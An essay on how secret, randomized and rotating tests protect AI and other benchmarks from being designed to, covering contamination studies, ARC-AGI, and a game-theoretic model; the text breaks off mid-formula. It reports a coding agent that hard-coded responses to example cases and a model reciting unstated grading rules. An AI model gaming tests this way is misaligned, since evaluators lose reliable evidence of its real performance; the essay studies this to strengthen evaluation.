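# Secret, randomized and rotating tests as defenses against designing to the test

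## How a known test loses its meaning, and three ways to protect it

Designing to the test means shaping a system so that its score on a known test improves more than its performance in actual use. The problem can arise wherever one party builds something and another grades it. Crash laboratories test cars, benchmark organizations test processors, anti-doping agencies test athletes, and evaluators try to judge software agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user, now mostly by using a large language model) before release. The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and holds that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in obscure programming languages, applies the law to AI benchmarks.

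In all of these fields, a developer builds the system under test and gains from a good score, while a tester chooses the test cases, runs them or publishes the result. The trouble starts when information passes from the tester to the developer. Testers limit this flow mainly by hiding test cases, drawing them at random or replacing them.

### A marketplace with 100 disturbances

Simulated marketplaces are a convenient example because researchers already build them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft environment in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for businesses. The agents search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay, but no real money moves. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market of 100 agents. The model under test controls 20 of them, and the original model controls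 the other 80. The researchers run the market under ordinary instructions, under deadline pressure, or with instructions to exploit other traders. They also released the simulator, the saved markets and the evaluation code, so other researchers can repeat the test and developers can rehearse it.

Suppose a tester builds a market of this kind to decide whether a shopping agent is ready for customers. The tester lists 100 kinds of disturbance, such as a seller who promises one phone to two buyers, or a buyer who confirms a delivery that has not arrived. A scenario is one concrete test case, with a particular seller, phone, price and day. The tester creates scenarios with a scenario generator, a procedure that turns a random number, the seed, into a scenario. The same seed always gives the same scenario, so the tester can rerun any scenario exactly. The scenario distribution is how likely each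 scenario is to come up, and here each of the 100 kinds of disturbance has a probability of 1%.

The tester publishes ten of the kinds and scores agents on those ten. A developer then tunes an agent until it succeeds in 95% of scenarios of the ten published kinds. On the other 90 kinds it succeeds in 60%. Its true average over the distribution is

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 60% = 63.5%.

If the agent scored 60% on every kind before the tuning, the work raised its published score by 35 points and its true average by 3.5, so the real gain was a tenth of the published one. The published score can also rank agents wrongly. A rival that scores 80% on all 100 kinds would be 15 points behind on the published test, even though its true average is 16.5 points higher.

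### Accident and intent

A developer can arrive at 95 and 60 without meaning to. A learning system adjusts to whatever raises its score in training, so if training contains only ten kinds of disturbance, it may overfit, settling on behavior that works only for those ten. Selection by people has the same effect more slowly, because a team that tries many versions and keeps whichever scores best ends up with methods that suit the test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of whether language-model benchmarks measure what they claim to, warns that test items are likely to contaminate training data even when developers act in good faith, and that years of progress on one popular benchmark overfit the field's techniques to it.

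Deliberate tailoring is easier to recognize by looking inside the system. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes processor benchmarks, found a case in an Intel compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. According to SPEC's note, which ServeTheHome reproduces, the compiler used prior knowledge of one benchmark program's code and data to speed it up with a transformation that had narrow applicability. SPEC stopped publishing results that used this transformation, and TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* reports that it also amended the records of about 2,600 results.

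Software agents are easy to tailor to a test because a developer can write knowledge of the test directly into the program. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), a critique of agent evaluation, points out that a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks. It also gives a milder, real example in STeP, then the top agent on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena. STeP used hand-written policies for the benchmark's tasks. To reach a user's profile, for instance, it added a fixed suffix to the site's address, which fails if the site changes its address scheme. The paper acknowledges that STeP's developers wanted a way to compose policies for tasks known beforehand, so they were not cheating, but a company that chose a browsing agent from the leaderboard would still have misread the score.

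In some recent cases, it is hard to tell accident from intent, as when the developer is itself a program. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build other agents, showing them two example cases per task and holding back six. One coding agent delivered a database-analysis script of 2,073 lines that sorted each request by phrases taken from the two examples, then ran queries written for those examples. The script scored 96 out of 100 at the end of development but failed all six held-out cases.

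A score of 95% looks the same whether a training run drifted there or an engineer typed in the answers, and even close inspection may not reveal which happened. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, a solver infers a rule from small colored grids. The puzzles' makers write in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that they believe leading models have overfitted to the two earlier editions, "either incidentally or intentionally". They cite a model that used the puzzles' color code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. This suggests that the model had been exposed to ARC data, but doesn't show whether the overfitting was intentional. Testers therefore do better with defenses that work regardless of intent, and can leave intent to whoever decides on penalties. *AI Agents That Matter* reaches a similar position on practical grounds, because designing one benchmark without shortcuts is much easier than inspecting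 every agent for them.

### What each defense withholds

A secret test uses a held-out set, meaning scenarios that the developer does not see until the tester has scored the system. In the marketplace, the tester might still publish ten kinds of disturbance as examples and score agents on the others.

Randomization keeps the developer from knowing which scenarios the test will use until the tester draws them. The developer may know all 100 kinds of scenario and have a copy of the generator, but if the tester draws the seeds after the developer has handed over a frozen agent, the developer has to prepare for the whole distribution.

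With rotation, the tester replaces scenarios on a schedule or after a set number of uses, so what a developer learns about the current ones soon goes out of date.

Testers often combine these defenses, but each can be used without the others, and cases where one is used nearly alone show its weakness. The organizers of the first ARC-AGI edition used secrecy without rotation. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), they used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions between 2020 and 2024 and gave out an estimated 10,000 scores on them. A single score tells a contestant almost nothing, but thousands of scores, each showing whether a change to a program helped, can gradually reveal what the hidden tasks are like. This is one form of leakage, which is any flow of information about hidden scenarios to the developer or the system. A more direct form occurs when the tester has to send the tasks to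 a model on its owner's servers, which is why *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls one of its two hidden sets "semi-private".

*REASONING GYM* (2025) offers randomization without secrecy, through open generators that produce unlimited fresh reasoning problems with adjustable characteristics. Randomization stops protecting a test once the seeds are public. *Sophon* (2026), for example, a test of spatial reasoning in models that process images, also has a public generator, and its maintainers have announced that they evaluate with seeds 42, 43 and 44. Anyone can therefore produce the exact test, so the maintainers rely on a request not to train on it and on a contamination statement with each submission. They hold fresh seeds in reserve in case the current ones end up in training data, and switching to those would restore the protection.

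LiveBench, a language-model benchmark with public questions, uses rotation without lasting secrecy. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, the maintainers replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole set turns over in roughly six months. The protection holds for models whose training ended before the questions came out, but fades for models trained later. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) objects that new public test data quickly ends up in developers' training collections, and that constant replacement makes long-term progress hard to track.

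Keeping individual test items secret may also not be enough. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchleaking", where a benchmark's own examples enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", where a developer never trains on those examples but generates similar ones, tunes to the answer format or guesses what the grader rewards. Secrecy stops benchleaking but does much less against benchmaxxing, which requires knowing only the general style of the test.

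### Two gaps

The generalization gap is the score on scenarios the developer knew minus the score on fresh ones from the same distribution. For the marketplace agent, it is 95 − 63.5 = 31.5 points if the fresh scenarios are drawn from all 100 kinds. If the tester leaves out the ten published kinds, the agent scores 60% on the fresh scenarios and the difference is 35 points, so it helps to specify which kinds were included.

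The gap is useful but easy to misread. An agent that acts at random scores equally badly on old and new scenarios, so its gap is zero, as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which trained game-playing agents on 500 generated levels and tested them on unseen ones, found small gaps in some games because the agents did poorly on both. Comparing the two scores also assumes that the fresh scenarios are no harder than the known ones. In *CAE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that write engineering solvers, the model GPT-6.1 Sol scores 52 on public cases and 42 on held-out ones, but the two groups differ in physical inputs and coverage, so some of the ten-point gap may be unrelated to designing to the test.

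The deployment gap is the score on fresh test scenarios minus performance in actual use. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces it to mismatches between the real world and the simulators or historical data that developers use to train agents. Suppose half of all disturbances in the live marketplace are of a kind the tester never thought of, and the agent handles 40% of those. Its success rate in use is then 0.5 × 63.5% + 0.5 × 40% = 51.75%, and the deployment gap is 11.75 points.

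Secrecy, randomization and rotation all address the generalization gap. Used well, they would bring the reported score down from 95% to about 63.5%. They do nothing about the remaining 11.75 points, because the missing disturbance is in neither the published scenarios nor the hidden ones. Even a hidden test that accurately measures performance in a simulation predicts performance in use only if the simulation is realistic.

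In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that rates cars, introduced a frontal crash test in which a barrier strikes only the outer quarter of the car's width, always on the driver's side. Car makers strengthened their vehicles, and IIHS encouraged them to start with that side if this got improvements to more vehicles sooner. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that when the institute later ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good ratings, only one performed well enough for a good rating. Hiding the test date or picking cars at random would not have revealed this, because no test in the rating program struck the passenger side. Adding a passenger-side test did help, and IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* reports that virtually every vehicle the institute tests now earns a good rating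 on both sides. Both tests are public, so designing to a known test does little harm where the test covers what matters in use.

### How many draws it takes to find a weakness

Suppose the marketplace agent has one specific defect: it pays twice whenever a seller relists an item during checkout. Let q be the share of scenarios, weighted by probability, in which the defect shows. A single random draw misses it with probability 1 − q. If the draws are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − q)^n, and so the tester finds it with probability

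P = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

For a defect that covers 5 of the 100 kinds of disturbance, q is 5%. Five draws have a 23% chance of finding it, and the tester needs 59 draws for a 95% chance. If none of the five kinds is among the ten published ones, repeating the fixed public test will never find the defect.

| Share of scenarios with the weakness (q) | Found with 5 draws | Found with 59 draws | Draws needed for 95% |
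|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 20% | 67% | over 99.9% | 14 |

The formula can also be used to interpret a clean run. A defect that affects at least 5% of scenarios would go undetected in 59 draws less than 5% of the time, so a clean run is fair evidence that any one defect affects fewer than 5% of scenarios. It is weak evidence about defects that affect 1%.

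These figures assume that the defect shows every time a relevant scenario comes up. If the agent pays twice in only half of those cases, the effective share falls to 2.5% and the tester needs 119 draws. But a tester who never draws the same kind twice has better odds than the formula gives, because 59 different kinds out of 100 would include at least one of the five bad ones about 99% of the time.

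Whether 59 draws are practical depends on the resources each scenario requires. A short programming problem requires almost none. In a simulated market, each draw may need its own run, and Wang, Shi and colleagues made 45 test runs in total to compare five models.

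## Measuring how much a known test inflates scores

A tester can measure the generalization gap with a similar test that no developer has seen. The tester creates new scenarios by the original method, matches their difficulty to that of the old ones, and runs the same systems on both sets. The settings have to stay identical because they can also change scores. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the research organization Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and controls it, moved one model's score on a coding benchmark by up to 15 percentage points, which is more than many of the gaps testers look for.

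When a system scores lower on a fresh test than on the published one, the fresh test may simply be harder, so testers compare the drops of several systems. Suppose a new shopping agent falls from 90% on the published marketplace scenarios to 75% on fresh ones, while an agent built before the published scenarios existed falls from 90% to 85%. The older agent could not have been tuned to the published scenarios, so its 5-point drop estimates the extra difficulty, and the other 10 points of the newer agent's drop are probably inflation. The two agents should start from similar scores, because a harder test can lower a weak system's score more than a strong one's.

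### How many scenarios the comparison needs

Chance alone will make the two scores differ. If an agent passes a share p of scenarios, its measured pass rate over n scenarios has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the difference between its pass rates on two independent sets of n scenarios has twice that variance. At a pass rate of 70%, the standard error of the difference is therefore √(0.42/n).

By convention, a gap counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5%. For an 80% chance of clearing that threshold (80% power), the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. Setting 2.8 × √(0.42/n) equal to a gap of 0.05 and solving for n gives

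n = 2.8² × 0.42 / 0.05² ≈ 1,317,

or about 1,300 scenarios in each set. A 10-point gap needs only about 330, but a 2.5-point gap needs about 5,300. Showing that one agent's gap is 5 points larger than another's takes about 2,600 if the agents' results are independent, and fewer if they tend to fail on the same scenarios.

The formula also assumes that each scenario adds new information. If the marketplace agent handles every double-sold phone the same way, the hundredth one adds little, and 1,300 scenarios of ten kinds are much less informative than 1,300 of many kinds.

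Small fresh sets also make rankings unstable. *MS MARCO* (2021), an analysis of a benchmark for search systems, compared a public leaderboard based on 5,793 queries with a private set of 45. The top public entry had an expected rank of third or fourth on the private set, depending on the metric, but with only 45 queries it is hard to tell whether the drop came from overfitting or chance.

### A fresh ImageNet that turned out harder

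In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the original sources, following the original labeling instructions. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

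The latest models tended to lose less accuracy on the new images than older ones did. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points, while a much weaker, older method lost 12.5. If years of tuning to the old images had caused these drops, the latest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most past results to learn from. The order of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old ImageNet set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder for the models. They could not exclude overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount.

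Recht and colleagues also showed how much scores depend on which images are chosen. When ImageNet was built, paid workers picked out the photos that showed a given object, and the share of workers who pick a photo is a rough measure of how easy it is. Recht and colleagues made three new test sets from one pool of correctly labeled photos. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test when the new photos matched the original ones in how often workers picked them. It was 3.2 points lower on a set of photos that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on the most frequently picked photos.

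*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why even the matched set was too hard. Recht and colleagues had estimated each photo's share from about ten workers, so some confusing photos got high shares by luck. The new photos came from a pool with more confusing photos than the original set, so selecting for high measured shares let many of these lucky ones through. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins look rigged, but more flips would show that they are fair. When Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 workers per photo, the average share was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5 points.

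If a tester matches new marketplace scenarios to old ones by their pass rates in a few trial runs, and the new ones come from a harder pool, the matching will introduce the same bias. Rerunning the trials on the selected scenarios would reveal the bias.

### A fresh arithmetic test with better controls

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 arithmetic word problems modeled on the public set GSM8K. Human annotators wrote the problems without help from language models, and other annotators solved each one without seeing the intended answer. The researchers discarded problems on which the two answers differed and matched the rest to GSM8K by number of solution steps and size of the answer.

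They then checked whether the new problems were as difficult as the old ones. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K's release also scored about the same on both sets.

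The largest drops in score from GSM8K to GSM1k were 8%. (*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* and *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, both quote 13%, but the GSM1k paper gives 8%.) Scores dropped for Phi and Mistral models of almost every size, but little or not at all for the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization explains part of the inflation. Even so, Phi-2, which dropped 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems.

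These controls make the GSM1k drops much better evidence of inflation than the ImageNet ones, but each control has a weakness. People may not notice what makes a test harder for a machine. In a small human trial on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found no significant difference between people's accuracy on the old and new images, although every model did worse on the new ones. Older systems can reveal such difficulty only if they solve a fair share of the problems, and language models from before 2021 solve few word problems.

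Errors in the answer key can also make a fresh set look harder. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited six physics benchmarks and found wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all of them. A hastily written fresh set could easily contain more such errors than an old one that many users have corrected.

### What tests of 2026 models show

Zhang and colleagues tended to think that sufficiently strong models learn to reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. Recent results on coding agents make this less reassuring. MaxxBench, a 2026 benchmark by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE and updates the tests to match. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, which limits contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated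 the comparison and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

The drops are larger than any in GSM1k, but changing a requirement can make a task harder, which may explain part of them. The two models also lost similar amounts, as they would if the test were simply harder, and Kimi stayed ahead.

The same paper has other evidence that doesn't depend on matching difficulty. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, an automatic judge found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules missing from its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on 1. The researchers also let four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, keep writing after answering a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in the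 coding test HumanEval with their reference solutions.

The researchers then rescored the four models on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The 16.6-point drop probably overstates how much the detected leaks inflated ERNIE's score, because the model could have solved some of those items anyway. Undetected leaks would add to the inflation.

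American models have memorized test material too. *BYOB*, an article on building benchmarks, describes an audit in which OpenAI gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash a task number and a brief hint from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the original code fixes.

Other recent comparisons find no inflation. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, scored 47 model configurations on 615 public and 205 private items, and no model did systematically better on the public ones. The comparison appeared in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so developers had little time to tune to the public items. With only 205 private items and a pass rate near 70%, the sample-size formula implies that a single model's gap would have to be around 10 points to be detected reliably. The result is most useful as a baseline for later models.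 *NitiBench+* plans to use its own two splits this way, and treats a model that scores far higher on the public split as having seen it.

### Why heavy use of a test can do little harm

The best evidence against widespread overfitting comes from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. A typical contest has a public leaderboard that entrants can watch and a private one that stays hidden until the end (*Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025). When the organizers split one pool of data at random, neither part should be systematically harder, which removes the main confounder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two leaderboards across more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

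*The Ladder* (2015), an earlier analysis of a single contest with 1,785 valid submissions, supports the same conclusion. The 50 best submissions generally did slightly worse on the public data than on the private data.

One exception is a contest on Higgs boson data, in which a team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

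Kaggle entrants normally see scores on the hidden data but not the correct answers, and each score reveals little. Reusing a test also did little to inflate the scores of image classifiers. Recht and colleagues suggest this is because researchers interacted with the test in limited ways and because standard training methods produce models so similar that choosing the highest scorer adds little inflation. Under such conditions, with a large test set, a tester should expect a small gap. A larger gap is likely if the scenarios or answers can reach the training data, if the test is small, or if the developer can write rules for particular scenarios. A published set of marketplace scenarios meets all three of these conditions unless it is very large.

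Models often keep their ranking on fresh data even when their scores fall, as happened on ImageNet. The ranking may be enough for a buyer who only wants the best of several agents. But a tester deciding whether an agent is safe to release needs the score itself to be accurate, because inflation can push an agent over the threshold even if every rival's score is equally inflated.

### Training on the test task

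A fresh set cannot detect preparation that raises scores on old and new scenarios alike. *Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studied such preparation in 56 base models, using GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The paper defines training on the test task as using knowledge of the kind of task in training, for example by adding question-and-answer material, without using the test items themselves. It treats this practice as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

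For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same additional training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU or 600,000 math examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. Older models given this training also beat older models without it by a similar margin, which supports the explanation that the newer models' advantage came from similar training.

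Memorized answers are unlikely to explain newer models' advantage on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (grade-school questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles), newer models had no apparent advantage in the original format but gained one when the researchers turned the same questions into MMLU-style multiple choice. Skill with that format would have raised scores on a fresh set of multiple-choice questions just as much as on the old set.

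Whether such training counts as designing to the test depends on whether the gain carries over into use. Suppose a developer trains a shopping agent on thousands of home-made scenarios in the simulator's message format, and the agent scores 85% on both published and fresh scenarios, so its generalization gap is zero. The improvement is real if live sellers write in the same format, but otherwise much of it may be lost in use, which would widen the deployment gap.

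Giving all systems the same preparation before the test makes comparisons between them fairer. This requires suitable training data and computing power, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires enough access to train each system, which a developer may refuse. The resulting scores don't measure how well any of the systems will do with real customers.

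## Choosing what to keep secret

In the marketplace, a tester can hide the scenarios, the seeds, the generator, the distribution, the scoring rule, or the weights that combine several results into one number. Knowing any of these helps a developer prepare in a different way, and hiding each has a drawback.

### What a developer can do with each part

A developer who has the test scenarios can store a suitable response to each one. Hiding the scenarios prevents this, but it also keeps outsiders from finding errors in them. And a developer who learns only that its agent failed 40% of the hidden scenarios doesn't know what to repair.

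Seeds let anyone who has the generator reproduce the test scenarios, but they are useless without it. They are the easiest part to keep secret, because the tester can draw new ones in seconds and publish the old ones after scoring, so that others can rebuild the scenarios and check the result.

A developer with access to the generator can practice on as many scenarios as it likes. The tester wants some of that practice, but an agent can also learn the generator's quirks. For example, if the marketplace generator always gives dishonest sellers an account less than a week old, an agent trained on its output could learn to refuse every new seller. It would score well but have no protection against an established seller who turns dishonest. Hiding the generator makes such quirks harder to exploit, but it also makes them harder for outsiders to notice and report, and it deprives honest developers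 of practice material.

A developer who knows the test's distribution of situations knows which ones count most toward the score. If late deliveries make up 40% of the test and stolen accounts 1%, work on stolen accounts will barely raise the score, however much they hurt customers. But if the tester hides the distribution, buyers don't know what mix of situations the score averages over. Developers can also infer the distribution as the test is used. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on test design, points out that a benchmark with new questions every month protects each month's questions but lets developers work out what kind of questions will follow.

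Developers who know the scoring rule are tempted to raise their scores without improving the system. The same chapter recounts how hospitals in New York State began to avoid severely ill patients after the state published death rates for heart surgery. Secrecy would hardly have helped, since any hospital could have guessed that deaths counted. A secret rule is also unfair where several behaviors are reasonable, because developers can't build to a standard they don't know. For example, when a buyer complains, an agent could reasonably demand a refund at once or collect evidence first.

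On the website Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers, and a published formula turns the votes into a ranking. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues write that Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest, and they conclude that testers should keep aggregation rules private too. But publishing only the best of 27 versions raises the score under any formula. Even if all 27 were equally good, the luckiest would score about two standard errors above its true level, so limiting private entries would do more to prevent this than hiding the formula.

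### Is it enough to hide the seeds?

Cryptographers have a rule, which Auguste Kerckhoffs argued for in 1883, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A leaked key is much easier to replace than a leaked design, and experts can find the flaws in a public design before an enemy does. A tester who followed the rule would publish the generator, the distribution and the scoring rule, and hide only the seeds.

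The comparison holds for replacement and outside scrutiny, but not for protection. A cipher key is safe because there are too many possible keys to try. The marketplace generator may accept billions of seeds, but it produces only 100 kinds of disturbance, so a developer who practices on 10,000 random scenarios will see each kind about 100 times without having to guess the seed. The tester also has to show the agent every scenario to run the test, whereas people can use a cipher without giving an enemy the key.

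Practice also matters because practicing on a generator changes the agent that the tester wants to measure, whereas studying a good cipher doesn't help an attacker read messages. The tester loses nothing by publishing a generator that the agent can master only by learning to deal with real sellers. But if the agent can master a generator by learning its quirks, fresh seeds won't reveal the problem, because every new scenario has the same quirks.

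### How dense practice weakened ARC-AGI

The first two ARC-AGI editions had private test tasks that resembled the public ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, keeping the tasks private protected against memorization, but not against developers who could cover the space of possible tasks with practice material. A model generates new puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. A developer can repeat this for millions of puzzles, until most hidden puzzles resemble one the model has practiced. The winning team in the 2025 competition used synthetic puzzles, along with further training during the test, to reach 24% on the second edition with a small model.

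The puzzles' makers believe that leading models came to overfit through this kind of practice. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's color code unprompted, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" when given grids of plain numbers. It could have learned the code from the public tasks alone, so this doesn't show that the hidden tasks leaked or that Google trained on millions of imitations.

The third edition replaces the puzzles with small games in which an agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. Its makers published 25 games and kept 110 private, half of them for testing commercial models and half for the competition. They deliberately gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones and made them harder. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

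An experiment with harnesses, software that surrounds a model and guides its play, showed why the makers distrust results on public games. Hired researchers built harnesses for three of the public games, and the makers then tried them on the whole public set. In a variant of one game, a harness raised the model Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%, but in another, the model scored 0% with or without it.

With this remedy, the difference between public and private scores no longer measures the generalization gap, because the private games are harder and come from a different distribution.

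When the edition came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% on the private games. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The score for each completed level is the ratio of the human baseline number of actions to the agent's, squared, so an agent that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. The percentages are therefore not shares of games solved. If Astra had been equally efficient on every level, 62.7% would mean that it finished all of them with about 26% more actions than the baseline.

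Memorized answers probably don't explain a rise this large, unless the private games leaked. The rise shows that models can now handle games that differ from the published examples, which they could barely do six months earlier, but it doesn't show where the ability came from. The makers describe a kind of tuning, practice on many home-made games in the same format, that would raise the score without helping in other domains, and their private games cannot rule it out. Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view, so the score depends heavily on the harness as well as the model. To find out how general the ability is, a tester would have to use problems outside the ARC-AGI format.

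### A game between tester and developer

ARC-AGI's makers responded by hiding the distribution the tasks are drawn from as well as the tasks themselves. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for doing so. The paper carries a notice from NeurIPS 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. The same group's paper on public and private benchmarks is a preprint under review.

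Their model has a set F of all tasks that matter. A task is a whole type of problem, such as one kind of disturbance in the marketplace, so the developer can know the task without knowing the individual scenarios. Each task has a weight μ for how much it matters in use, and the tester wants the best weighted average over F. But the tester can pose only some of the tasks, and the developer may know of others, for instance from its customers' complaints. The tester first announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then picks a model, and the tester makes any random draw and publishes the score only afterward.

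Suppose the tester publishes a fixed list of tasks, and the developer picks whichever model scores best on it. Now add an important task that is not on the list and that a different model handles better. The developer still picks the same model because its payoff hasn't changed, but that model is no longer the best one for users. Truong and colleagues conclude that for any fixed published list that leaves something out, there is some set of tasks and weights for which the developer picks the wrong model.

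The theorem doesn't show that every published test fails in practice. A published list could work well if its tasks need the same skills as the unlisted ones. The paper also attributes the problem to fixed selection itself, but Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the argument doesn't apply to a fixed list that stays secret, because the developer has to guess what is on it.

Truong and colleagues next consider a tester who draws a single task at random from a secret stock and publishes the score on that task. A developer who wants the highest expected score will pick the model that does best on average over the tasks it thinks might come up. If π̃ stands for the probabilities it assigns to those tasks, the users' loss compared with the best possible model satisfies

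loss ≤ 4B · TV(μ, π̃).

B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have no task in common.

Say that all 100 kinds of disturbance matter equally, and the developer thinks that the tester will draw from 90 of them. The distance is then 0.1 and the loss at most 0.4B. If the developer expects only the ten best-known kinds, the distance is 0.9 and the formula gives 3.6B, which is no help, since the loss can never exceed B. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is below a quarter. (The proof is looser than necessary. Comparing the two models' scores task by task gives 2B · TV, which is informative up to a distance of one half.)

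The formula doesn't include the number of tasks the tester actually has, so a tester with only ten tasks can get a developer to prepare for 100 if the developer believes any of the 100 might come up. This is the result's most attractive feature but also its most fragile, because developers can hire former testers, compare notes and study past scores. According to the paper, developers' beliefs are also not always measurable or consistent. Secrecy also can't make a developer prepare for a disturbance that neither side has thought of.

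Randomness alone matters less here than the paper's emphasis suggests. A developer who cares only about its expected score treats one random draw from a known list the same as a published average over the whole list. The extra breadth comes from the developer not knowing what is on the list. The model also has only one developer. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies a related game in which several developers compete and can each spend resources to inflate their scores. Competition could matter for a one-task test, because a developer who cares only about coming first might gamble on a narrow specialty.

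### An experiment with simulated developers

Truong and colleagues tested their argument in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU. They used the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills that could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. They then treated each question as a task that needed these skills in certain proportions. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among the skills, so improving one meant giving up some of another. The pool held 400 tasks, and the tester knew only the 90 that needed nothing beyond four of the skills.

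When the tester published its tasks, the developer concentrated on those four skills, and publishing more tasks from the same stock couldn't fix this. A developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks to train on came close to the best possible result for users when the tester drew a task in secret. The advantage of secrecy over publication grew with the number of skills the developer knew about and the number of tasks it had sampled.

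The experiment uses real questions, but the developer is an optimization procedure that behaves as the theory assumes. The results therefore show that the effect can survive limited data, but they provide no evidence about what a company would believe about a secret test or whether it would spread its effort accordingly.

### How quickly the secret wears out

A score on one task is too noisy to be much use to a buyer, so real testers use many tasks. Suppose the tester uses k tasks in each round and the developer sees which ones they were. Over t rounds the developer learns what the tester tends to ask. If the developer knows all of F and at first believes that tasks come up as often as they matter, Truong and colleagues bound the loss by

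loss ≤ 4B · kt/(kt + |F|),

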